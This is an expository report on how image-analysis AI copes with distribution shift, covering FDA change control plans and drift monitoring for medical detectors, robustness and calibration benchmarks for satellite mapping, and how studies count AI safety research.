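Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Soliman points out that 510(k) does not require a prospective test on patients. Devices of low or moderate risk with no equivalent go through De Novo review, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval. On every route, reviewers evaluate a particular version of the software. The maker generally has to apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

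Makers therefore tend to sell locked models, whose parameters do not change after validation. The hospital runs the same software that the FDA reviewed, and the same image always gets the same score. But the images can still change. The duty to apply again comes from a change to the AI device, so replacing a hospital's X-ray machine does not trigger it, even if the new machine's images push half of all patients above the alarm threshold. If the maker then wants to correct the scores, that change to the device may need its own application.

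In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of decision-support programs that it does not regulate as devices. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026).

### Authorising a change before it happens

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a device's maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application.

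The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on 4 December. The 2025 edition, issued on 18 August, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list what else the guidance covers, including labelling, quality-system obligations and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance is only advice, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court for an injunction.

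The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific, testable changes. The maker also states how often it will make them, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same update or each will get its own. Suitable changes include retraining on more data, supporting new makes of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. A plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

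The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. Developers must not have access to the test images. These images should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data, so the FDA is in effect asking for external validation of every update.

The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If every update were allowed to lose two points of sensitivity against its predecessor, five updates could lower a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test. To prevent a similar problem between companies, Congress requires a competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan to compare its product with the version that the FDA reviewed, unless the FDA has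 since cleared the updated one.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, one update might raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms while another lowers the scores for images from a new scanner. Each could be harmless alone, but together they could make the device miss real cases.

### A pneumonia detector on a new scanner

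One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and works with particular X-ray machines. Its plan lets the maker add machines without a new application if tests show that performance on them is statistically equivalent to performance on the machines already covered.

The same approach would suit a pneumonia detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that its maker wants to recalibrate for each new scanner. Suppose the maker uses the rank-matching correction that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on mammograms, which converts only the scores. The plan would have to state in advance:

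- which scanners qualify, such as digital chest X-ray machines above a given resolution
- that only the conversion of scores may change, while the network and the alarm threshold stay fixed
- how staff will check that the mix of patients has not changed, since the correction mistakes a rise in disease for a scanner effect
- how radiologists will establish the true diagnosis for the test images
- the sensitivity and specificity the corrected detector must reach, and the statistical test
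- how hospitals will learn of the new version, and how they can return to the old one

Fitting the correction takes few images and no diagnoses. Testing it takes many more images, and they need diagnoses. Suppose the plan requires the maker to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity on the new scanner is above 85%. If the true figure is 90%, the number of pneumonia patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is

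n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 223,

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% chance. At a hospital where 10% of X-rays show pneumonia, the maker would have to collect and diagnose about 2,230 of them. With a pass mark of 80% it would need only 56 pneumonia patients, so the pass mark largely determines the cost. The FDA leaves that choice to each application. Its own examples use letters such as x% and z% in place of numbers.

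Once the FDA has authorised the plan, later events would have these consequences:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A new scanner meets the specification and the corrected detector passes | The maker releases the correction, records it and updates the labelling |
| The corrected detector fails | The maker records the failure and does not release the correction |
| The maker takes diagnoses from hospital records instead of the agreed panel of radiologists | Probably a new submission, even if the detector passes |
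| The maker extends the detector to CT scans | New submission |
| The maker adds detection of collapsed lungs | New submission |

In its examples, the FDA also requires new submissions for a ventilator program whose maker had to change its source of correct answers, a skin-lesion program extended to thermal cameras, and the feeding-tube program extended to collapsed lungs. A maker may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

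### Could a model that updates on every image fit?

The FDA's guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model without human review, and the agency is willing to consider plans for such devices. It suggests that makers set limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with reviewers early.

The testing requirements are harder to meet. In a department that takes 300 chest X-rays a day, a model that updates after every image would go through 300 versions a day. The maker could automatically test each version on a stored set of 2,230 images, but those images come from scanners it has already tested, so a version that has adapted badly to a new scanner might still pass. Test-time adaptation needs no labels, but to test the model on the new scanner, the maker needs diagnoses for that scanner's images. Collecting 223 confirmed cases would take this department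 more than a week, and by then the model would have changed over 2,000 times.

The basic version of test-time training discards its changes to the network after each image, which would avoid most of this conflict. If the method's random cropping is repeatable, the whole procedure is a fixed function of the image, and a maker can test it like any locked model. However, the network then can't build up its adaptation over many images.

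Limits on the updates also help if only a few numbers can change. A correction that shifts and rescales the scores has two such numbers, so the maker could test eleven values of each, or 121 combinations, on labelled images from several scanners and let the software choose within that range. Tent changes tens of thousands of parameters in a typical network. Testing two values for each of just 50 parameters would take about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the maker could limit every parameter and still not know how badly the worst combination would perform.

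On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such devices may keep adjusting after deployment, and stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reported that American and British officials were still developing their approaches.

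Regulators could offer the same bargain for a non-generative classifier that updates itself, such as a pneumonia detector. It would protect patients only if monitoring could detect a failure quickly.

### What drift monitoring can detect

Drift monitoring means checking whether a deployed model's inputs or performance have shifted since validation. The FDA suggests drift as one possible trigger for retraining, and asks makers who have no plan to monitor real-world performance to explain why they don't need one. Inputs are much easier to monitor than performance because monitoring them requires no diagnoses, but either can change without the other.

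In Soliman's lung scans, added noise barely lowered the network's detection rate, though any monitor of image quality would flag it. In one unaltered scan, the network missed all ten nodules, and a monitor looking for changes from the original scan settings would have had no reason to flag that scan.

Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detectors on chest X-rays, using artificial changes and the arrival of COVID-19. They found that a model's performance alone did not reliably show whether its inputs had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patient.

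A simple monitor that tracks the share of X-rays the pneumonia detector flags illustrates the trade-off. If a hospital takes 250 X-rays a week and 10% show pneumonia, the detector flags 18% on average, with a weekly standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

| Week | Sensitivity | X-rays with pneumonia | X-rays flagged | Distance from normal, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 10% | 18% | 0 |
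| Flu season | 90% | 20% | 26% | 3.3 |
| Faulty detector | 70% | 10% | 16% | 0.8 |

An alarm based on the share of X-rays flagged goes off in flu season, although the detector works as well as before. It does not go off when a faulty detector misses three times as many cases, because the share flagged remains within normal variation. Confirmed diagnoses would reveal the fault in a week, because sensitivity drops by 20 points and its standard error among 25 pneumonia patients is 6 points. To find those 25, however, the hospital needs a reliable diagnosis for all 250 patients, including the roughly 210 the detector did not flag.

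Radiologists usually read these X-rays anyway, so their reports can provide diagnoses with little extra work. The reports are less useful if the radiologists have already seen the detector's output, since they may repeat its mistakes. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects results from many practices, so a hospital can compare its figures with those of others. This should help distinguish a fault at one hospital from a flu season, which would affect many at once.

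### Lessons from Canadian hospitals

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs imaging models inside a hospital's own image archive. Six Canadian hospitals have installed it, though four of them mainly use it on past images. The platform records the inputs, outputs and version number of every run, which lets staff monitor drift. Each model first runs in silent mode, with its results hidden from clinicians. If a deployed model's performance gaps or calibration cross a set limit, it goes back to silent testing. If the problem persists, the hospital restores the earlier version.

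Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three models at the Montreal Heart Institute received 607 jobs analysing angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries. The only failures were 92 jobs that the platform rejected before a model ran because the study held no images of the right type. The platform showed staff the reason for each failure. An audit of models awaiting use found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan. None of those models had reached clinicians.

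Doctors' ratings were a weak measure of accuracy. Over 13 weeks, doctors rated 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than at others. The approval rate for all reports could be anywhere from about 12%, if every unrated report was bad, to about 97%, if every one was good.

One of the models, CathEF, estimates from an angiogram how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Among 207 patients at two hospitals, it had an AUC of 0.84 for detecting reduced pumping. It did worse when the comparison ultrasound was done more than two days after the angiogram, possibly because the patient's heart had changed in the meantime. A monitoring system could wrongly flag this drop in performance as a fault in the model.

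Kadoury and colleagues say their versioned labels and preset criteria for updates are the kind of record that the FDA's change control guidance calls for. Their evidence is limited because it comes largely from one hospital, they built the platform themselves, and they report no effects on patients' health.

### Europe

In the European Union, most image-analysis software needs a certificate from an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists these as risk management, testing, data governance, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The FDA's guidance recommends similar work, but the European duties are legally binding.

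The AI Act has its own version of the change control plan. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. A maker could probably reuse much of an American plan here. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from several countries coordinate their rules, has also issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

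The European duties do not yet apply to these devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, including medical devices (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, the Medical Device Regulation governs updates to a pneumonia detector in Europe.

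### Research or paperwork

The FDA has arguably asked mainly for documents. A change control plan is a document, the guidance sets no pass marks, and little of the evidence reaches the public. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and 81.6% left out the age of the people studied. A hospital whose patients are older than average could not tell from most summaries whether the device had been tested on people of similar age. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

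In 2023 Sahiner, Chen and colleagues at the FDA also reviewed the causes of drift in medical AI and possible remedies. Two other FDA scientists worked with Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, on a model that recalibrates itself as patients' outcomes become known. The team derived a mathematical guarantee that, on average, the model would do about as well as a locked one or better. Unlike entropy-based adaptation, the method needs the true outcomes, but a regulator could more easily accept such a guarantee than a good benchmark score. In 2024 ARPA-H, a research agency in the same government department as the FDA, opened a funding programme called PRECISE-AI for tools that detect and correct a loss of accuracy in clinical AI.

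All of this work concerns measuring a model's performance and restoring it after a change. The FDA's rules give makers less reason to build networks that cope with any scanner, because recalibrating for each new scanner model is a cheaper way to satisfy a reviewer. That may be enough for a hospital when it knows about the change, such as a new machine. A plan protects the hospital less when a technician alters a setting without telling anyone, because the maker can't recalibrate for a change that its monitoring has missed.

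## Satellite images from new regions, years and sensors

Distribution shift is routine in satellite mapping. A program that maps land use may process images from a new country, a new season and a new satellite in the same afternoon, whereas a hospital replaces its scanners every few years. Developers can train the program only on places where people have labelled buildings and fields, and then they run it on the rest of the world.

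### Accuracy by region in FMoW-WILDS

FMoW-WILDS, part of the *WILDS* collection, tests how well a model performs on images from new years and regions. The model assigns each satellite photograph to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The photographs come from Functional Map of the World, a set of high-resolution images from more than 200 countries. Developers train on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, choose their settings on images from 2013 to 2016, and test on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. A second test set covers the training years, for comparison. No location appears in both the training and the test images.

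The benchmark's two scores are average accuracy over all test images and worst-region accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of five regions. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a paper on domain generalization, still uses both. The table shows a standard network's accuracy (%) in each region, as reported in *WILDS*.

| Region | Images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
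| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

Worst-region accuracy fell by 26 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. Accuracy in Africa, one of the two easiest regions in the training years, fell by almost 37 points.

The loss in accuracy on African images barely changes the average because these images make up only about 11% of the test set, judging by the regional figures. A network that got every African image wrong would still average about 49%, only 4 points below the score in the table.

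Worst-region accuracy can also hide poor performance in individual countries, since each region's score is an average over many of them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses FMoW-WILDS in a procedure that selects models by their performance on their worst subgroups.

### Why Africa, and who bears the errors

Africa and Oceania have far fewer labelled images than the other regions, but scarcity alone does not explain the result, because Oceania has the fewest and accuracy was still highest there in the later years. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania look more like those in data-rich regions, while Africa's are more distinctive and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. African images also show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single houses, a difference in category mix known as label shift.

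To test how much newer labels would help, *WILDS* replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total number the same. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, recovering 16 of the 26 lost percentage points.

Changes over time also reduce accuracy by themselves. *Wild-Time* (2022) measured a drop in average accuracy from 58.1% to 54.1% on its version of the dataset, with lower accuracy in years further from the training data. *WILDS* found a gradual decline, with no sudden drop attributable to WorldView-3, a new satellite that entered service in 2014.

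Three specialised training methods scored between 30.0% and 31.7% on the worst region, slightly below ordinary training. One of them, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group of training images has the highest loss. The groups in this test were years, so the method did not specifically prioritise images from Africa.

Users in a region with few labels also can't easily find out how badly a model performs there, because worst-region accuracy can't include the region until someone labels test images from it. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) built a new dataset for *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, partly because images from Africa and Oceania are scarce.

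In PovertyMap-WILDS, another dataset in the collection, models predict the wealth of places in Africa from satellite images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in urban or rural places, whichever is lower. It was 0.60 when the training data included some places from the test set's countries and 0.45 when it included none. An aid programme could use such predictions to choose the poorest fifth of places. If predicted and true wealth follow a normal distribution, the programme would reach about 50% of the truly poorest fifth at a correlation of 0.60 and about 41% at 0.45, compared with 20% if it chose at random.

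Crop maps have a different weakness because errors in one direction do not cancel out. Suppose 30% of a district's fields grow maize and 40% sorghum, and a model trained where maize dominates labels half of the sorghum as maize. The map then shows 50% maize and 20% sorghum. A ministry using this map would overestimate the damage from a maize disease and miss half of the damage from a sorghum failure. After an earthquake, the same kind of mistake could send rescuers to the wrong villages if the model had learned to recognize collapsed concrete buildings but the villages are built of mud brick.

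### What changes between two satellite pictures

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A house 10 metres square covers 400 pixels at the half-metre resolution that commercial satellites can achieve. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites with free images, has 10-metre pixels in its sharpest bands, so the same house covers one pixel. A network that recognises houses by their roof outlines cannot do so at this resolution.

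Satellites also differ in which parts of the spectrum they record. An ordinary photograph has three bands (red, green and blue), while Sentinel-2 has thirteen, some of them infrared, where healthy leaves are very bright. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works at night and through cloud but produces images that look very different from photographs. A network built for three bands can't accept thirteen without changes to its first layer.

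When a satellite looks down at an angle θ from the vertical, the roof of a building of height h appears h × tan θ away from its base. For a 30-metre building at 25 degrees, that is 14 metres, or 28 half-metre pixels. The same building casts a 17-metre shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and an 82-metre shadow when it is at 20 degrees. Fields change from brown to green and back with the seasons. Haze adds scattered light, more of it in blue than in infrared, which changes colours as well as contrast.

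Even clear images contain information about the weather. In *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, Mocharla and Patel (2026) tested whether models store this information. They fitted a linear formula to predict the temperature, rainfall, sunlight, air pressure and soil moisture at a place on a given day from each model's internal description of an image. On average, the formula explained 64% of the variation for a model called TerraMind and 35% for one called DOFA. For several others, it did worse than guessing the mean. Models for which the formula worked better also tended to do better on tasks that depend on the environment. Weather information can help a model identify a crop, but it could also become a shortcut, like the clues in X-rays that identified the hospital.

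### Pretraining on many satellites

TerraMind and DOFA are geospatial foundation models, which developers pretrain on satellite images, mostly without labels. Many of these models learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. As with road scenes, users can keep the pretrained network frozen and train only a small module.

Some of these models try to handle differences between sensors. DOFA computes the weights of its first layer from the wavelengths of the bands it receives, so it can accept images from satellites with different bands. Panopticon treats images of one place from several satellites as versions of the same picture and learns similar representations for them, so that, ideally, a farm in Kenya looks much the same to the model whichever sensor captured it.

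Results so far are mixed on whether pretraining helps. *PANGAEA* (2024), a benchmark with tasks from many regions and sensors, found that pretrained geospatial models do not consistently beat networks trained from labels alone, and that the resolution and bands used in pretraining matter. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining tends to make models more robust when labels are scarce, and proposed a form of test-time training that uses several kinds of data about a place. Test-time training suits mapping better than driving because a map of last month's harvest is not needed immediately, so the model has time to adapt.

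Scores for these models are hard to compare across papers. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark under the same kind of test. The scores agreed closely in most cases, but they differed by at least 5 points in 47, including 18 in which they differed by at least 10. Two papers reported 30.1 and 62.2 mIoU for CROMA on a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, and gave too little detail to explain the gap. The 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, and 39% released no model. Corley and colleagues also note that using training and test images from neighbouring places can inflate accuracy. FMoW-WILDS guards against this by keeping training and test locations separate.

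### EarthShift's paired tests

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) compared models under real shifts in the data instead of relying on published scores. Each test pairs two datasets for the same task, one similar to the training data and one that differs in source, period, region, scale or sensor. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much performance it loses under the shift.

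Researchers tested eight geospatial foundation models on eleven tasks covering five types of shift, alongside general vision models and networks trained only on labels. The geospatial models did about 20% worse on the shifted data. Model size, architecture, pretraining and adaptation method made little difference, and the general models and label-trained networks were about as robust. No model was best throughout. When the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, each of the top three models came first in only one or two types of shift.

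This is strong evidence that pretraining on satellite images does not by itself protect a model in new places. It is weaker evidence about why models fail, since two datasets from different sources usually differ in more than one respect. *RSPDBench* (2026), which tests models on controlled defects in image products, makes this criticism of EarthShift and similar benchmarks.

*Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing* (2023) separated the causes by using pictures of the same rooftop solar panels in France from two providers. The researchers trained a network on Google images reduced to 20 centimetres per pixel, then tested it on Google images at 10 centimetres (a change of resolution), on images of the same size from the French mapping agency (a change of camera and conditions) and on Google images from outside France (a change of place).

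### Rankings and calibration under simulated damage

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nils Lehmann at the Technical University of Munich, tests whether the models that perform best on clean satellite images remain the best on degraded ones. It adds simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the images at five levels of severity, which gives full control over the damage.

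They also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a model labels 600 images with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and labels 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

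The study covered 16 frozen networks. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The table gives results averaged over four classification datasets, with accuracy for all 16 networks combined.

| Images | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error, satellite pretraining | Calibration error, photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
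| Blur, level 3 | 66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Noise, level 3 | 15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

On clean images, the satellite-pretrained networks and the others were equally accurate and equally well calibrated. On damaged images, nearly every network became overconfident. At cloud level 3, the networks averaged roughly 70% confidence but were right about a third of the time. The satellite-pretrained networks had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of damage type and severity, although their accuracy was only slightly lower.

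The ranking of the networks also changed under cloud. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 networks, about 83 kept the same order by accuracy between clean images and cloud level 3. Only about 64 kept the same order by calibration, slightly more than the 60 expected by chance. Swin-Tiny, a small network pretrained on photographs, had the highest calibration error on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud level 3 (0.09). TerraMind's error rose from 0.027 to 0.51. A mapping agency would therefore learn almost nothing from calibration on clean images about which network's confidence to trust under cloud.

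Reducing the labelled training data had a similar effect. When Lehmann and colleagues cut it from 75% to 1% of what was available, the accuracy ranking stayed mostly the same but the calibration ranking did not. Calibration was worst with the fewest labels, which is a problem for regions where labels are scarce.

The standard remedies did little. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a single number chosen on clean images to correct its confidence, left the error of the satellite-pretrained networks at 0.40 under cloud level 3. Combining five small modules helped somewhat, but unevenly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, as an operator might to send them for human review, stopped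 improving accuracy as the damage increased, because the networks made many errors with high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that satellite pretraining makes a network's internal description of an image change little when the image is damaged. The small module on top would then receive nearly the same input as for the undamaged image, so its confidence would barely fall. In their measurements, the networks whose internal descriptions changed least tended to become more overconfident. Panopticon's descriptions also changed little, yet it made the fewest confident errors. The networks with satellite pretraining also differ from the others in design and size, so the kind of pretraining may not be the cause.

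The simulated damage is also crude. At level 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so no method could recover the label, and a real operator would discard the picture. The result still matters, because if a model's confidence stays high when the image shows only cloud, it gives the operator no reason to discard the image. It is unknown whether fully retrained networks behave the same way. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had already tested satellite models on twelve kinds of image damage, but measured only accuracy.

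Other researchers detect distribution shift using signals other than the model's confidence. *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, by Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, presents TARDIS, which uses a model's internal activations to check whether an image resembles the training data, without changing the model. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors that test each image with detectors that test a window of recent images, and finds a trade-off between how well a detector works and how quickly it responds.

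### Who pays, and whether regulation explains it

Much of the funding for this research is public. Germany's economics ministry helped fund the calibration study through a national centre for machine learning in Earth observation, and the country's university excellence programme also contributed. The European Commission paid for part of the study through ThinkingEarth, a project that builds foundation models for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme.

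Defence and intelligence agencies were involved in this research earlier. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the competition that produced the Functional Map of the World dataset. Mocharla works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the US military.

Humanitarian users are the third group. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built a benchmark for finding objects in satellite images across climate zones, disaster types and regions, and *Introducing RWDS* presents it as a tool for humanitarian and climate work. Caleb Robinson of Microsoft's AI for Good lab co-wrote both TARDIS and the audit of 152 papers. The critical papers also share authors. Hannah Kerner co-wrote EarthShift and the audit, and Lehmann and Isaac Corley co-wrote the audit and the calibration study, so the three papers' results are not fully independent.

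None of this work appears to be subject to an approval process like the FDA's. The audit's six recommendations, which include releasing models and building one shared testing tool, are for authors, reviewers, conferences and benchmark maintainers. Robustness research in satellite mapping still continued after 2021, and EarthShift, RSPDBench, MMEarth-Bench and the calibration study all appeared in 2026. This suggests that safety regulation isn't necessary to keep such research going.

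A weaker claim, that regulation changes what researchers measure, is harder to judge. Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration scores in the same 152 papers. Medical imaging has regulators, but Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in very few studies there too. The comparison is imperfect, because a company may calibrate its product carefully for the FDA and publish nothing. In published research, though, having a regulator has made little visible difference to whether anyone checks a model's confidence.

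## Whether this work counts as AI safety research

Whether this work counts as AI safety research matters more to funders, governments and researchers than to a hospital recalibrating a detector. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect which projects funders choose, which advisers governments choose and what researchers read. Several teams have counted AI safety papers, and their totals depend heavily on how they classify research on image models.

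### Counting by definition

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, wanted to know whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, so they first had to decide what AI safety research is. They collected 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to sort them by title and abstract into four classes:

- AI ethics, on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
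- AI safety, on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control
- reliability and explanation, for narrow or deployed models
- general machine learning, for everything else

Silva and Oduro use the definition of safety in the frameworks that leading AI companies publish, because those frameworks determine which risks a company acts on. By this definition, safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

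The growth gives no information about vision research, because Silva and Oduro classify the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability. Under their rules, a network that misses pedestrians in fog is a reliability problem, and so is an attack on an image classifier, although a similar attack on a language model counts as safety. They do not report how many reliability papers appeared each year, but they plan to release their labels.

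Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), which studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see how separate the safety and ethics communities are. Silva and Oduro's own collection included 4,317 of those papers. Roytburg and Miller follow the broad 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, so they count robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. They had labelled 1,882 of the 4,317 shared papers as safety, and Silva and Oduro's model sorted those 1,882 as follows.

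| Class under Silva and Oduro's rules | Share (%) | Papers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3 | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0 | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1 | 604 |
| AI ethics | 9.6 | 181 |

The two teams disagree by a factor of more than three about how many of these papers are AI safety research. The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because these labels come from a first pass in which the model had to choose ethics or safety when unsure. A second pass removed 31% of the safety candidates, mostly because safety was only a minor topic in them. If the matched papers passed this second check at the average rate, only about 19% of the 1,882 would remain.

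Vision robustness accounts for an unknown share of the 583 reliability papers, which also include work on uncertainty and explanation for other narrow models. The labels look fairly sound. When Silva and Oduro used a different language model to repeat the first pass on a sample, the two models agreed on the class of about 95% of papers, after weighting to match the whole collection.

### The missing vision conferences

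Four of the ten conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing and three cover ethics. None specialises in computer vision, medical imaging or remote sensing. The collection includes general methods such as Tent, which appeared at a machine learning conference, but leaves out much of the applied work. For example, the ACDC road images appeared at the vision conference ICCV, and Roschewitz and colleagues' correction for new mammography scanners appeared in the journal Nature Communications.

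Silva and Oduro's collection omits CVPR, the biggest vision conference, which accepted 13,111 papers between 2020 and 2025, according to yearly totals in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). Adding them would enlarge the collection by 19%. Even if none of CVPR's 2025 papers concerned frontier AI safety, the safety share for that year would fall only from 6.4% to 5.6%, so the collection would still show growth in safety research. The effect on the reliability class could be much greater, because CVPR publishes many papers on narrow vision models.

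Medical imaging shows the same gap. Phuntsho and colleagues found 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images, about a third of the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's six-year collection. Most of those studies did not test robustness at another hospital, but they show how much research on the kinds of vision models that are deployed appears outside the ten conferences.

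Studies of broader topics give only partial evidence of whether this research has grown. Yearly counts of domain adaptation and test-time adaptation papers would show this more directly, but a non-exhaustive search for such counts at CVPR, ICCV, ECCV, the medical imaging conference MICCAI and the remote sensing journals found none.

*Vision Language Models* (Lin, 2025) matched abstracts from CVPR and two machine learning conferences against a list of topic terms. Between 2022 and 2025, a category combining robustness, unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and safety grew steadily. Medical imaging also rose, while autonomous driving and remote sensing grew slightly. The combined category is a poor measure of vision robustness because it could also include a paper on preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. Papers on language models and on models that combine images with text rose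 from 16% of abstracts in 2023 to 40% in 2025, so some of the category's growth may come from them.

Khanbayov and Kurban tracked keywords at CVPR and four other conferences from 2017 to 2025 and found modest, uneven growth in papers on robustness. The five conferences together published about eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a topic needed eightfold growth to keep its share. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that robustness became diluted.

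Their result does not necessarily contradict Lin's, because the two studies define robustness differently and cover different conferences. Neither suggests a collapse. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares topics in language processing, machine learning and vision before and after 2022. Vision robustness is not among the five topics it lists as having shrunk most, which are classical inference, fairness theory, offline reinforcement learning, the training of deep networks, and learning on graphs.

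### If safety covers all harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the widest definition, which they call the Safety Conception: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. They distinguish the concept people think they use from the one that guides their decisions. Many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

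They argue that the wide definition would be the best one to have, not that it describes current usage, and they give two reasons. First, it helps a researcher studying a biased classifier and one studying a deceptive agent see that their topics are connected, since both are trying to prevent harm. Second, it encourages funders and governments to judge each proposal by how much harm it would prevent, without first asking which community it comes from.

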